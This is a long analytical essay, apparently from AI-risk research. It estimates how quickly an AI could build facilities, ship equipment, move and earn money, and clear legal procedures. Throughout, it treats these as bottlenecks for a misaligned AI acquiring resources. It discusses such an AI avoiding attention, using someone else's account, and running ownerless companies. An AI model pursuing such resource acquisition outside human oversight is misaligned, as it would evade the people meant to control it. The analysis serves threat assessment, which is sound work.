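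Crowding is harder to avoid. Electricians can't wire a room while pipefitters fill it with scaffolding, and a crane can lift only one load at a time. The Mechanical Contractors Association of America estimates that workers lose 10 to 30 percent of their productivity when several trades have to share a space. If a contractor doubles its crew and each person gets 30 percent less done, the work goes only 1.4 times as fast.

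Building at more sites avoids crowding, but it doesn't make the first one open sooner. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 very large factories, each built by around 2,000 construction workers. With 40,000 workers, all 20 could be built at the same time, but production still couldn't start until a factory was complete.

Working at night helps more, because it adds hours without adding people to the same space. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working day and night, with AI managing deliveries, could build a large factory in three to six months instead of one to two years. That is a guess that assumes plenty of capable robots. An AI that relied on human workers would need to find enough of them for night shifts, as Crusoe did.

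### How much time could better planning save?

A planner could remove a lot of waste from construction. In the 1990s, the construction researcher Glenn Ballard found that crews completed only a little over half the tasks on their weekly plans, often because materials were missing or earlier work was unfinished. But a missed task delays the opening only if it is on the critical path, so halving the number of missed tasks would not halve construction time.

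The rough estimate below is for a typical US data centre that takes three years from the decision to build. The 18 months of construction are at the top of the usual range and include five months for fitting out, based on Epoch AI's figure of 150 days. The other durations and all the savings are guesses.

| Stage on the critical path | Months | Low saving | High saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site, designing and applying | 6 | 3 | 5 |
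| Waiting for permits and the grid | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Putting up the building | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| Installing and testing equipment | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 5 | 14 |

Design and paperwork are mostly thinking, but someone still has to test the soil and negotiate with the landowner. A good permit application can prevent extra rounds of questions, but it can't otherwise shorten the wait for approval. During construction, a planner can save time by catching design errors early and making sure that crews have what they need. In the high estimate, construction time falls from 18 months to 12, which is how long the first two Abilene buildings took, although Crusoe needed crews working day and night to build them that fast.

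On these figures, an AI could cut the project's time by 14 to 39 percent, making it 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. The 3 to 5 months saved in the first stage come mainly from faster thinking. The other savings depend on better decisions, so an AI that thought faster than people but planned no better would save less.

The wait for a grid connection affects the result most. If permits and the connection took five years instead of one, the project would last seven years, and the same savings would be only 6 to 17 percent of that time. A planner that switched to on-site power could save years if it could get generators and permission to run them.

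## How fast can physical goods be moved?

Crews can't install a machine until it arrives. In August 2026, a container from China typically took five to ten weeks to get through a port in the United States or northern Europe. A plane can deliver the same goods in under a week if they are light enough to fly and valuable enough to justify the cost.

### From the factory to the buyer

The freight company Flexport (2026) tracks the median time between goods being ready at a Chinese factory and their container leaving the destination port. In early August this was 37.6 days to the US West Coast, 66.1 to the East Coast and 57.6 to northern Europe. The table adds the time for the last stretch by truck or train to these figures. Its rail and air times are typical of recent years.

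| From China to | By sea | By rail | By air |
|---|---|---|---|
| US West Coast | 39–45 days | No railway crosses the Pacific | 3–7 days |
| US East Coast | 67–70 days | About 7 weeks, by ship to California and then by train | 3–7 days |
| Northern Europe | 59–62 days | About 3 weeks | 3–7 days |

A buyer in New York could therefore have saved more than two weeks by shipping goods to California and sending them on by train. A good planner would find this kind of saving, but it disappears if too many other buyers do the same.

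The ship is moving only part of the time. At 16 knots, about 30 kilometres an hour, the 10,600 kilometres from Shanghai to Los Angeles take 15 days. The rough split below combines sailing times at that speed with port figures from 2025.

| Stage | US West Coast | US East Coast | Northern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing | 15 days | 28 days | 36 days |
| Ship in the destination port | 4 | 2 | 2 |
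| Container in port after unloading, including customs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Everything else | 16 | 33 | 17 |
| Total | 38 | 66 | 58 |

The ship times come from FDD Global's *Shanghai Shipping Exchange released in December 2025 the average berthing time*. "Everything else" includes the drive to the Chinese port, the wait for a ship with space, loading, and stops or detours on the way. Much of this time is probably spent in queues. Flexport measured the trip to the East Coast at 53.6 days in February, 12.5 days fewer than in August, although the ports were no farther apart in August.

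Trains between China and Europe usually take two to three weeks. Cranes have to move the containers onto different trains twice, because the rails in Russia and its neighbours are further apart than those in China and most of Europe. Border closures can also stop trains on the main route, as happened for almost two weeks in September 2025, when Poland closed its border with Belarus.

Air freight spends an even smaller share of its time moving. Sending goods by air from Shanghai to Los Angeles or Frankfurt takes three to seven days, but the flight takes only half a day or slightly more. The rest is spent collecting the goods, passing security checks, waiting for a flight, clearing customs and delivering the goods. Doubling the speed of the plane would save about six hours.

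### Longer routes in 2026

Container ships began avoiding the Red Sea in December 2023, after Houthi forces in Yemen started attacking ships there. Going around southern Africa instead of through the Suez Canal lengthens the average voyage between Asia and Europe by about 30 percent, according to UN figures that Schuler (2026) reports in *UNCTAD Forecasts Zero Growth in Global Maritime Trade in 2026*. At 16 knots, that adds about eight days, but a freight forwarder says in *2026年全球海上贸易可能零增长？* (冯, 2026) that voyages to Europe which used to take 30-odd days now take 10 to 15 days longer, or about 50 in all.

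War in the Middle East made matters worse from late February. By early March, traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, measured by the size of the ships, had fallen by about 95 percent. The strait carries few containers from China to Europe, but a lot of oil. 冯 reports that UNCTAD, the UN's trade agency, estimates ship fuel will stay 70 to 80 percent more expensive than before the conflict. Spot prices for container shipping more than doubled between January and August.

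Ships are now returning to the Suez Canal. In early October it carried 36 percent of the container capacity that could use it, up from 8 percent between 2024 and mid-2026 but well below the 80 percent it carried before the attacks, according to MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal* reports a faster return between the Far East and Europe, where services using the Red Sea had 63 percent of capacity.

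New queues can form at ports while some ships use the shorter route and others still take the longer one. A ship that leaves Shanghai eight days after another but uses the Suez Canal reaches Rotterdam at about the same time, so both need a berth at once. *Suez Canal Return Won't Resolve Global Shipping Congestion, DHL Warns* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the freight company DHL expects the switch to the shorter route to take another 6 to 12 months.

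### What sets the minimum

Ships could go faster, but the extra fuel would be expensive. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, but a faster ship runs its engines for less time, so the fuel for a whole voyage rises roughly with the square. Going from Shanghai to Los Angeles at 24 knots instead of 16 would save five days and use about 2.25 times as much fuel.

Some buyers pay for speed anyway. The American shipping line Matson runs a service from Shanghai to California that takes about 11 days. Before March 2026, Matson charged about $10,000 for a 40-foot container, while shipping one on an ordinary ship cost about $4,000, according to a forwarder interviewed by 冯. The price on ordinary ships has since risen to about $10,000.

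Loading and unloading also take time, because a port has a limited number of berths and cranes. Sea and Job reports that very large container ships spent an average of 34.2 hours at the berth on each visit in 2025. More cranes can help, but they get in each other's way if they work too close together.

Customs officials physically inspect only a few percent of the containers that enter the United States. For the rest, an importer can usually send the paperwork while the ship is at sea, so writing it faster saves no time. Good paperwork can prevent questions, but it can't rule out an inspection, which may add anything from a day to more than a week.

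On a fast ship with no long queues, a container might need 3 days to reach the Chinese port and get on board, 11 days at sea and 2 days to leave the American port. That is 16 days, less than half of the 37.6 that Flexport measured. An AI could save the other three weeks by choosing and paying for the right service and having the goods ready just in time for it, but a human planner could get most of that saving too.

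### Which waits are queues?

Large ships usually spend little time waiting outside a port. In 2025, the very large ships in the Sea and Job figures spent an average of 3.9 hours at anchor, about a tenth of their 38 hours in port. Perfect berth scheduling would therefore have saved them about four hours per visit. Small ships that serve local ports waited 7.7 hours, nearly a third of their time in port.

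Waits are longer when many ships arrive late and close together. In July 2026, late ships averaged six days behind schedule, and all 14 of Asia's busiest ports became less reliable, according to ITLN's *Asian port congestion drives sharp fall in vessel reliability* (2026). By October, congestion was taking up about 12 percent of the world's container-ship capacity, the most in four years, according to Schuler's *Port Congestion Ties Up 12% of Global Global Container Shipping Capacity* (2026). Average delays at ten US ports rose from 4.2 days in June to 6.3 in October, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Container Imports Hit Record High as China Trade Surges* (2026). At some Gulf ports in the Middle East, ships waited more than two weeks for a berth.

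Containers also wait between ships. About half of all containers change ships at least once, and each change adds about 18 days, according to PortCalls' *World Bank launches logistics performance evaluation tool*. A planner can avoid these changes where a direct service exists. But if a carrier skips a port to catch up on its schedule, the container may end up at another port and need an unplanned second ship.

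Choosing the right port also saves time. Imported containers leave the most efficient ports within three days of unloading but can take more than three weeks to leave the least efficient, according to the World Bank's *Why smarter logistics are essential for trade growth and jobs*. It attributes the longest waits partly to manual customs clearance, poorly targeted inspections and rules that differ between agencies.

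| Wait | Can a buyer's AI shorten it? | Can better port or customs management shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| For a ship with space | Yes, by booking early or paying more | A little |
| For a berth | Only by choosing another port or service | Yes, by spreading out arrivals |
| For a second ship | Yes, where a direct service exists | Yes, by coordinating connections |
| For customs | Partly, with complete and early paperwork | Yes, by targeting inspections better |
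| For the crossing itself | Only by paying for a faster ship or a plane | No |

Ports could use AI as well. Breakbulk News' *Ports Are Becoming Shock Amplifiers* describes how live information about ships, berths and trucks can help a port act before congestion gets worse. Acting early would shorten the queue for everyone, including a misaligned AI's shipments, but that AI can't make ports do this just by thinking faster. Ports also can't control some causes of congestion, such as typhoons and closed straits.

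### When is flying worth it?

Flying goods from China costs very roughly $5 a kilogram. Shipping 20 tonnes by sea in a 40-foot container for $10,000 works out to 50 cents a kilogram, so air freight is about ten times as expensive, even at 2026's high sea freight prices. Whether the difference matters depends on the goods being shipped.

| Item | Approximate weight | Approximate price | Air freight at $5 a kilogram | Can it fly? |
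|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack of 72 AI chips | 1.4 tonnes | $3 million | $7,000 | Yes |
| Large power transformer | 200 tonnes | $5 million or more | $1 million | No |
| Largest gas turbines | Over 400 tonnes | Tens of millions of dollars | Over $2 million | No |

Flying the chips costs about 0.2 percent of their price. If the rack loses its value evenly over four years, it loses about $14,000 a week, so a $7,000 flight that saves five weeks preserves about $72,000 worth of the rack's useful life. This fits with DHL's *The peak season that broke the freight calendar* (2026), which reports that semiconductors and data-centre equipment make up a growing part of air freight demand.

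Most large transformers are too heavy to fly. The Antonov An-124, the largest cargo plane still in service, can lift at most about 150 tonnes. The only larger one, the An-225, once carried a single object of almost 190 tonnes, but fighting near Kyiv destroyed it in 2022. A few transformers are light enough to fly, but a special charter would probably cost far more per kilogram than ordinary air freight.

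Flying a large gas turbine could be worth the cost, but it would have to travel in pieces, and a crew would then have to reassemble and test it at the destination. Companies have flown smaller, trailer-mounted turbines of around 30 megawatts to places that urgently needed power. An AI that chose many small turbines over one large one could therefore avoid shipping by sea, though it would pay more for fuel.

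Heavy equipment also moves slowly on land. A large transformer may need a special railway wagon or a trailer with dozens of axles, and engineers have to check the bridges along its route. Most of this preparation can happen while the factory is building the transformer, so a good planner can keep it off the critical path.

### Waiting for the last part

Suppose an AI in Los Angeles needs a machine with parts from three continents. All the parts are in stock, and the AI orders them on the same day. Once the last part arrives, a crew needs five days to assemble the machine.

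| Part | Weight | Arrival by sea or truck | Arrival by air | Cost of flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base from China | 10 tonnes | Day 40 | Day 6 | $50,000 |
| Spindle from Germany | 500 kg | Day 35 | Day 5 | $2,500 |
| Control unit from Ohio | 50 kg | Day 5 | Day 2 | $250 |

Without any flights, the machine is ready on day 45. Flying only the spindle doesn't change that date, because the crew still has to wait for the base. Flying only the base costs $50,000 and saves only five days, because the spindle then arrives last. Flying both brings the date forward to day 11, for $52,500. The control unit can come by truck, since it will still arrive a day before the base.

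Delays are more likely to hold up a project that needs several parts. If each of three parts has an 80 percent chance of arriving on time and the delays are independent, all three will arrive on time only 51 percent of the time. With ten parts, the chance falls to 11 percent. An AI could order early, buy spares, or put several parts on the same ship so that they arrive together even if the ship is late. Once the ship is late, thinking faster would help only if the AI could get a replacement part sooner.

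### When does shipping time matter?

Faster shipping hardly shortens an order that takes years. If a transformer takes 104 weeks to arrive, including six weeks of shipping, cutting the shipping to one week would still leave a wait of 99 weeks, which is only about 5% shorter.

Shipping can take up most of a plan's time even when the goods are already in stock. Suppose an AI wants 100 robots from a Chinese warehouse. Payment and packing take 5 days, shipping by sea takes 38 and setup takes another 5. Shipping is then 79 percent of the 48-day total. If each robot weighs 100 kilograms with packaging, flying them all would cost about $50,000. If air freight took 5 days, the plan would take 15 days and be 3.2 times as fast.

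### Buying or making goods locally

The AI could also buy equipment that is already in the right country. This may mean paying a distributor more, but it avoids international shipping and customs. If the AI wants its own stock, it has to pay for the goods early, pay for storage and insurance, and accept that the goods may become outdated. Companies often estimate that holding stock costs 20 to 30 percent of its value per year.

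Keeping a spare $5 million transformer would cost $1 million to $1.5 million a year, which could be a bargain if it avoids a two-year wait. Keeping a spare $3 million rack of chips would cost $600,000 to $900,000 a year. If a supplier has the same rack ready to ship by air, the spare saves less than a week, and it loses value the whole time it is in storage.

Local production makes sense if a suitable factory already exists. A nearby machine shop may make a simple metal part in a few days, though usually at a higher price per part than a Chinese factory would charge for a large batch. Building a factory just to avoid shipping would slow an urgent plan, since a new factory in the West usually takes at least two years to build. It might be worthwhile for an AI that expected to need thousands of machines over many years. But a local robot factory that imports its gears from China still has to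 wait for shipments unless it keeps enough gears in stock.

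## How fast can an AI move and spend money?

Many payments within the United States or the euro area now arrive in seconds, at any hour of any day. Opening an account can take weeks, and earning the money usually takes longer. An AI would have to do both before it could buy robots or electrical transformers, unless it already controlled someone else's account.

A payment starts with a message that tells a bank to move money, and sending that message may take a second. Settlement, which makes the payment final and lets the recipient use the money, may take a day. The buyer may then wait two years for the goods.

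### How quickly payments settle

A shop gets approval for a card payment within seconds but usually receives the money one to three business days later. This delay doesn't hold up the customer, who can leave with the goods at once because the card's issuer has agreed to pay.

| Payment | When the recipient can use the money | Hours | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 1–3 business days | Approval at any time | Set by the card issuer |
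| US batch transfer (ACH) | Same day, or 1–2 business days | Business days | $1 million for same-day |
| US large-value transfer (Fedwire) | Immediately | 22 hours a day, 5 days a week | Just under $10 billion |
| US instant transfer (FedNow, RTP) | Seconds | Always | $10 million, less at some banks |
| Ordinary euro transfer | Up to 1 business day | Business days | Set by the bank |
| Instant euro transfer | 10 seconds | Always | Set by the bank or customer |
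| International bank transfer | Minutes to more than a day | Depends on the country | Set by the bank |
| Stablecoin | Seconds to minutes | Always | Usually none |

Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, carries the largest of these payments. The average payment in 2024 was $5.4 million, though the median was about $18,000 (Federal Reserve, 2025). Fedwire closes at 7 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and reopens at 9 p.m. on Sunday, so a payment that just misses the Friday deadline waits 50 hours. The Federal Reserve plans to add a sixth operating day each week in 2028 or 2029, which would cut that wait to about 26 hours if the daily hours stay the same.

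The instant payment systems never close. FedNow, which the Federal Reserve also runs, raised its limit from $1 million to $10 million per payment in November 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025). Its private rival, RTP, did the same that February, according to Digital Transactions' *FedNow Announces a $10 Million Transaction Limit, Set for November*. At that limit, moving $1 billion would take 100 payments. But banks can set lower limits, according to America's Credit Unions' *FedNow to increase transaction limit to $10M*, and can restrict how much and how often each type of customer pays. FedNow handled 2.73 million payments worth $271 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Crowdfund Insider's *FedNow’s Rate Limit Increase to $10 Million “Pivotal”* (2026) reports. The average payment was about $99,000.

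Batch systems collect payments and settle them together at set times. ACH, the American batch system, has three same-day settlement windows. The dollar limit for same-day payments is due to rise to $10 million on 17 September 2027 (Nacha, *Increasing the Same Day ACH Dollar Limit to $10 Million*). Most same-day payments are now small. Nacha (2026) counted 1.4 billion of them in 2025, worth $3.9 trillion in total, or about $2,800 each on average.

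In the euro area, an instant transfer must arrive within ten seconds, day or night, according to the European Parliament's *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds*. Finance Magnates' *Europe’s Banks Brace for 24/7 Transfers* reports that banks there have had to offer these transfers since October 2025, when a €100,000 cap on them also ended. An ordinary transfer takes up to one business day, according to *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer*, a guide from Austria's central bank (OeNB). Most money still moves the ordinary way. In late 2025, instant transfers made up 25 percent of the credit transfers in the area's retail payment systems but only 8 percent of their value, according to the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026).

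### Payments between countries

Banks send most international payment instructions through Swift, a messaging network. Swift's *Unlocking last mile speed in cross-border payments* (2026) reports that 75 percent of payments reach the recipient's bank within 10 minutes. The recipient may wait much longer, because about 80 percent of the total time passes after the payment reaches the bank, while the bank checks it and credits the account. By Amdahl's law, even if payments reached the recipient's bank instantly, the average payment would be only about 1.25 times as fast.

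The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, tracks how long cross-border payments take from start to finish. In 2026, 57 percent of large payments between banks arrived within an hour and 93.9 percent within a business day, according to 日本時事新聞's *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (2026). The share arriving within an hour was 74.2 percent for recipients in North America and 26 percent for those in Africa. Smaller payments by companies and individuals seem to be slower. Only about 60 percent of the services that handle them promise delivery within a business day, though actual times may be better than promised.

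The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had found a similar spread in its 2022 analysis of Swift data. The median payment took less than two hours, but the median for individual routes ranged from under five minutes to more than two days.

An AI could avoid some of this waiting by getting payment details right every time, since Swift lists incomplete or incorrect details among the causes of delay. The other causes are harder for a customer to change. Some countries require official approval for payments in foreign currency, and some banks process payments only during business hours, so a payment that arrives on Friday night may not be processed until Monday.

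Stablecoins are digital tokens that a company promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually at one dollar each. A holder can send them anywhere in seconds or minutes, even when banks are closed. But few suppliers accept them. Glenbrook's *European Central Bank* reports an ECB survey finding that 0.2 percent of euro-area businesses take cryptocurrency for online purchases. Most buyers would therefore have to exchange their tokens for ordinary money first, which usually involves a bank.

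This became a problem in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday while holding $3.3 billion of the reserves behind the stablecoin USDC. People could still send USDC to each other all weekend, but its issuer, Circle, couldn't resume normal redemptions until the banks opened on Monday. On Saturday the price fell below 90 cents.

CTMfile reports that 17 banks are also preparing to pilot payments on a new Swift ledger, using bank deposits in the form of digital tokens. It adds that a local bank may still need hours for its final checks.

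### Delays that exist on purpose

Banks and governments deliberately delay some payments so that someone can check for fraud or other crime before the money is gone. The table gives typical or maximum delays.

| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| Large bank checks a new corporate customer | Around 3 months on average |
| Payment company Stripe holds a new seller's first takings | 7–14 days |
| US bank holds a large cheque | About 7 business days |
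| Bank examines the documents for a letter of credit | Up to 5 banking days |
| UK bank delays a payment it suspects is fraudulent | Up to 4 business days |
| UK authorities consider a suspicious payment | Up to 7 working days, then 31 days if they refuse consent |

The three-month figure comes from surveys by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to large banks. Some online banks open a personal account in minutes. A company account takes longer because the company has to be registered, and the bank then has to find out who owns and controls it and where its money comes from. A UK court can extend the 31 days by up to six months, and an account frozen under sanctions may stay frozen for years.

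These checks don't have to delay each payment. A bank can't spend an hour investigating a transfer that must arrive in ten seconds, so the EU moved some of the checks outside that ten-second window. Banks that offer instant transfers must screen all their customers against sanctions lists at least once a day, according to the ECB's *Instant Payments Regulation*. They must also compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer sends the money.

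The sender of an instant payment has little chance of getting it back without help. Banco de España's *Next Day 9 Changes Immediate Payments* (2025) warns that a bank can return the money only if the recipient agrees. Faster settlement therefore makes checks before a payment more important, and may give banks a reason to keep limits low for customers they don't know.

### Two large thefts

In February 2016, thieves sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 false payment orders within hours, totaling $951 million, in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. The New York Fed paid five, worth $101 million, and stopped the other 30, partly by luck. The address of the receiving bank branch in the Philippines contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under sanctions, and the match led staff to look more closely.

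Of the money that got through, $20 million went to Sri Lanka. A bank handling the transfer noticed that "foundation" was misspelled in the recipient's name and asked about it, and Bangladesh got that money back. The other $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it left the accounts within days. In total, checks saved about 91 percent of the money the thieves requested.

The payments took hours to send, but the theft had a lead time of nine months if one counts from when the accounts in the Philippines were opened. The response was also delayed. No one in Manila acted on Bangladesh Bank's request to stop the payments until the following Tuesday, after weekends in Dhaka and New York and a public holiday in the Philippines. Slow institutions can delay both an AI's plan and the people trying to stop it.

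Fewer people can delay a cryptocurrency transfer than a bank transfer. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in minutes, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. No bank clerk could question the transfer, and it was final almost at once.

Using the money took much longer. By 20 March, a month after the theft, the thieves had exchanged about 86 percent of the ether for bitcoin, according to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. Bitcoin is also hard to spend, because few suppliers accept it. Two months after the theft, about 69 percent of the money was still traceable and 4 percent was frozen. The amount since converted into ordinary money isn't public. The thieves kept far more than those in the Bangladesh case.

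### What AI agents can do with money

Payment companies are now building systems for purchases by AI agents. Mastercard has formed separate partnerships with OpenAI and the Chinese company Tencent (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026). In September 2026, it also announced an agent payment option with Alchemy, a blockchain company (PYMNTS, *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments*, 2026). Many standards are competing, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single one will win.

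Most of these systems start with permission from a person or company. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, the user signs a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy. The agent can then shop and pay without someone typing a card number, which may save minutes. The account still belongs to a customer whose identity a bank has checked, and the payment settles no faster than anyone else's.

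Agents have also tried to run businesses. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800, partly because Claude gave too many discounts and sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Newer models did better later that year, with few loss-making weeks. Today's models are far more capable than either, so the first shop's loss is weak evidence of what an AI could earn now.

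Andon Labs also has a simulated version, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in early 2026. A simulated year passes as quickly as the model can work through it, but in a real shop even a fast model has to wait for customers to buy things.

### How long would it take to earn a large sum?

FedNow can move $10 million in seconds. Suppose an AI has $10,000 and wants to earn the rest. The time depends on how quickly its money grows:

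| Growth | From $10,000 to $10 million | From $10,000 to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every month | 10 months | 17 months |
| Sixteenfold a year, as in the vending simulation | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 66 percent a year | 14 years | 23 years |

The last row is roughly what the Medallion fund, perhaps the most successful trading fund ever, earned before fees between 1988 and 2018. Its managers kept the fund to around $10 billion because their methods didn't work as well with more money. An AI might trade better than they did, but its large trades would also move prices against it. The vending machine would run out of customers long before it made a million dollars.

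A few software companies have come close to doubling their revenue every month, though for less than a year and a half. Lovable, a Swedish company whose AI tool builds apps, announced in July 2025 that it had reached $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after launch. Annualised revenue is the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, so it overstates what a growing company has collected. If Lovable's sales rose in a straight line from zero, it took in about $33 million over the eight months, from which it had to pay for staff and computing.

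Faster thinking would help more with making a product than with selling it, because customers need time to hear about the product and decide to buy it. Investors could supply the money sooner, but they usually want to know who they are dealing with, and large investments tend to take weeks or months to arrange. Eight months seems a reasonable guess for how long an AI would take to reach a few tens of millions of dollars if it earns the money honestly and does extremely well. It could take less time if AIs turn out to be much better at business than any company so far.

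### When would payment delay a plan?

Settlement time rarely matters for a large order. If an average power transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive, a payment that takes one day to settle is about 0.1 percent of the wait. A trusted buyer may not have to wait for the payment at all, because many suppliers send an invoice that is due 30 or 60 days after delivery.

A new customer usually has to pay at least part of the price upfront. A letter of credit can help, because the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once it has seen the right shipping documents. But the bank will want to check the buyer before making that promise, so an unknown company may save little time this way.

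The delays have a different effect when goods are already in stock. In the earlier example, an AI that flew 100 robots from a Chinese warehouse could have them working in 15 days. If an international transfer took one of those days, an instant payment would cut the total to 14 days. If the AI first needed a company account and the bank took 90 days to approve it, the plan would take 105 days, with 86 percent of that time spent waiting for the bank.

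Slow payment can hold up a purchase that would otherwise be almost instant. A customer can rent computers from a cloud company within minutes, so if a transfer got stuck over a weekend, it would account for nearly all of the wait. Paying by card would avoid this delay, up to the card's limit. Cloud companies also restrict how much a new customer can rent, and for a big order that restriction would probably matter more than the payment delay.

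An AI that already handled a company's purchasing would skip most of this, because the months of earning and checking would have happened before its plan began. It would have the company's accounts and record with suppliers, and perhaps a large balance to spend. Its payments would still be subject to limits and any approvals the company required, so the time needed to spend $10 million might depend on whether a second person had to sign.

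## How long do legal and official procedures take?

Registering a company usually takes less than a day, while a US federal lawsuit takes nearly three years to reach trial. An AI that writes flawless paperwork in seconds still has to wait for officials and judges, and most of its applications would move hardly any faster than those written by people. It could save far more time by choosing a different office, paying for priority, or persuading a government that the matter is urgent than it saves by writing quickly.

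### Why an AI would need official approval

Builders and suppliers want a customer they can sue for an unpaid bill. Land needs a legal owner, and running a power plant or importing certain equipment requires a licence. Government contracts can bring in a lot of money and sometimes access to official computer systems. Proper paperwork also makes a buyer look legitimate, which matters to an AI trying to avoid attention.

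AI systems are not legal persons, so they can't own property, hold a licence or go to court in their own name. If an AI negotiates a contract, the contract binds the person or company it acts for. In Britain, even a company must have at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity.

In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way for software to run a company. Someone would set up a limited liability company (LLC), a type of American company, and write into its rules that it must follow a certain program's output. That person would then resign as the only member, leaving the company with no human owner. Critics doubt that courts would accept this, and some states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Since 2021, Wyoming has let software manage an LLC, though the company still needs an agent in the state to receive legal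 papers. In 2024, Utah barred state bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

An AI using a company without human owners would not need to find a cooperative person, but the company would wait in the same queues as any other.

### What an instant application would save

| What mainly sets the time | Example | Time after applying | Saving from a perfect application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | Registering a UK company online | Usually within 24 hours | Hours at most |
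| Waiting period in law | First review of a large US merger | Usually 30 days | None, unless officials end it early |
| Waiting period in law | Public comment on a US regulation | Usually 30–60 days | None |
| Queue | First response to a US patent application | 22 months | None |
| Queue | US federal civil case that goes to trial | 33.7 months | Probably weeks |
| Queue | UK work visa, from abroad | Usually 3 weeks | Days at most |
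| Political judgment | US review of a foreign investment | Up to about 105 days, or longer if the companies refile | Some questions, but not the decision |
| Political judgment | EU public contract | 96 days on average in 2021 | Little |
| Political judgment | The EU's AI Act | 39 months from proposal to law | None |

These times run from the date the application arrives or the proposal is published, so writing faster shortens only the preparation before that date. As with building permits, a good application can also avoid extra questions, especially when officials want a lot of evidence.

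Companies planning a large US merger have to notify the government and then wait 15 or 30 days. Most hear nothing more, according to *During the Initial Waiting Period*. National Law Review reports that officials opened in-depth investigations into only 41 of the 2,006 deals filed in the 2025 fiscal year. Investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 took 9.9 months on average, down from more than 12 for most of 2025, according to Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026).

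An in-depth investigation starts with a demand for documents. Suppose gathering them takes the companies three of the 9.9 months. An AI that did this instantly would cut the total to 6.9 months and make the review 1.4 times as fast.

Officials can also shorten the wait. They can let a harmless merger go ahead before the waiting period ends, although they suspended this practice from February 2021 to February 2025, as American Action Forum notes. In July 2026, the Justice Department said it had returned to narrower document requests to speed up its investigations, according to Mondaq (2026).

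Where a case is filed can affect the wait for trial more than how well it is prepared. The 33.7 months in the table is the median wait for a civil trial in the year to June 2026, from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). Very few cases reach trial. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* lists 1,462 trials among the 355,243 cases that ended in the year to September 2025, or about 0.4 percent. The median wait for those trials was 17.1 months in southern Florida and 62 in Nevada, though Nevada held only 13. A company that could sue in either place might save years by filing in the faster one, but the law often leaves no choice, and the other side can ask to move the case.

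If another country has already allowed their claims, patent applicants can use a fast track that halves their wait to about 11 months, according to Miller Johnson's *Slowdown on Patent Prosecution Highway (PPH), But Still Twice As Fast* (2026). British visa applicants can often pay for a decision within five working days.

Political decisions are the hardest to plan for. The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June, after Nippon Steel had promised large investments and given the government a special share with veto rights. The purchase took 18 months, and most of that time had little to do with how quickly people completed the paperwork. Bidders for government contracts have slightly more control, but EU rules normally give everyone at least 30 days to bid. Officials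 won't compare the offers until the deadline, even if an AI submits one within an hour.

### Officials with AI

Governments can use AI too, which could shorten the parts of a procedure that applicants can't speed up themselves. US examiners of design patents, which protect how a product looks, now use an AI image-search tool called DesignVision. Their average time to a first response fell from 16.9 months to 14 within the 2026 fiscal year, according to *Strong progress continues on design patent examination* (2026). The patent office has also been hiring examiners, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the tool.

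The overall patent backlog fell about 7 percent between January 2025 and April 2026, to 776,995 applications, USPTO (2026) reports. But the average wait kept growing. It rose from 14.8 months at the end of 2020 to 20.5 in January 2025, according to USPTO, and had reached 22 by February 2026. Examiners may have been clearing the oldest applications first, which would raise the average for a while.

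Permit offices have begun to use similar tools. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California provided free AI software that checks house plans against building codes. This can save rounds of corrections, but a person still has to approve the plans.

### More filings, longer queues?

AI also makes it easy to send officials more work. The US patent office has 776,995 applications waiting and an average wait of 22 months, which implies that examiners start roughly 35,000 a month. If new filings matched that rate and then rose by 10 percent, the wait would grow by about 1.2 months every year.

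*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that the share of US federal civil cases filed by people without a lawyer rose from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT to 16.94 percent afterwards. Complaints that looked AI-written cited more law, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1 percent against 53.6 percent). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that by 2025, cases without lawyers were generating 158 percent more docket entries, such as motions and orders, in their first 180 days than before capable AI. The cases weren't ending any sooner. Only Congress can add federal judgeships, and the number has stayed at 677 since at least 2021.

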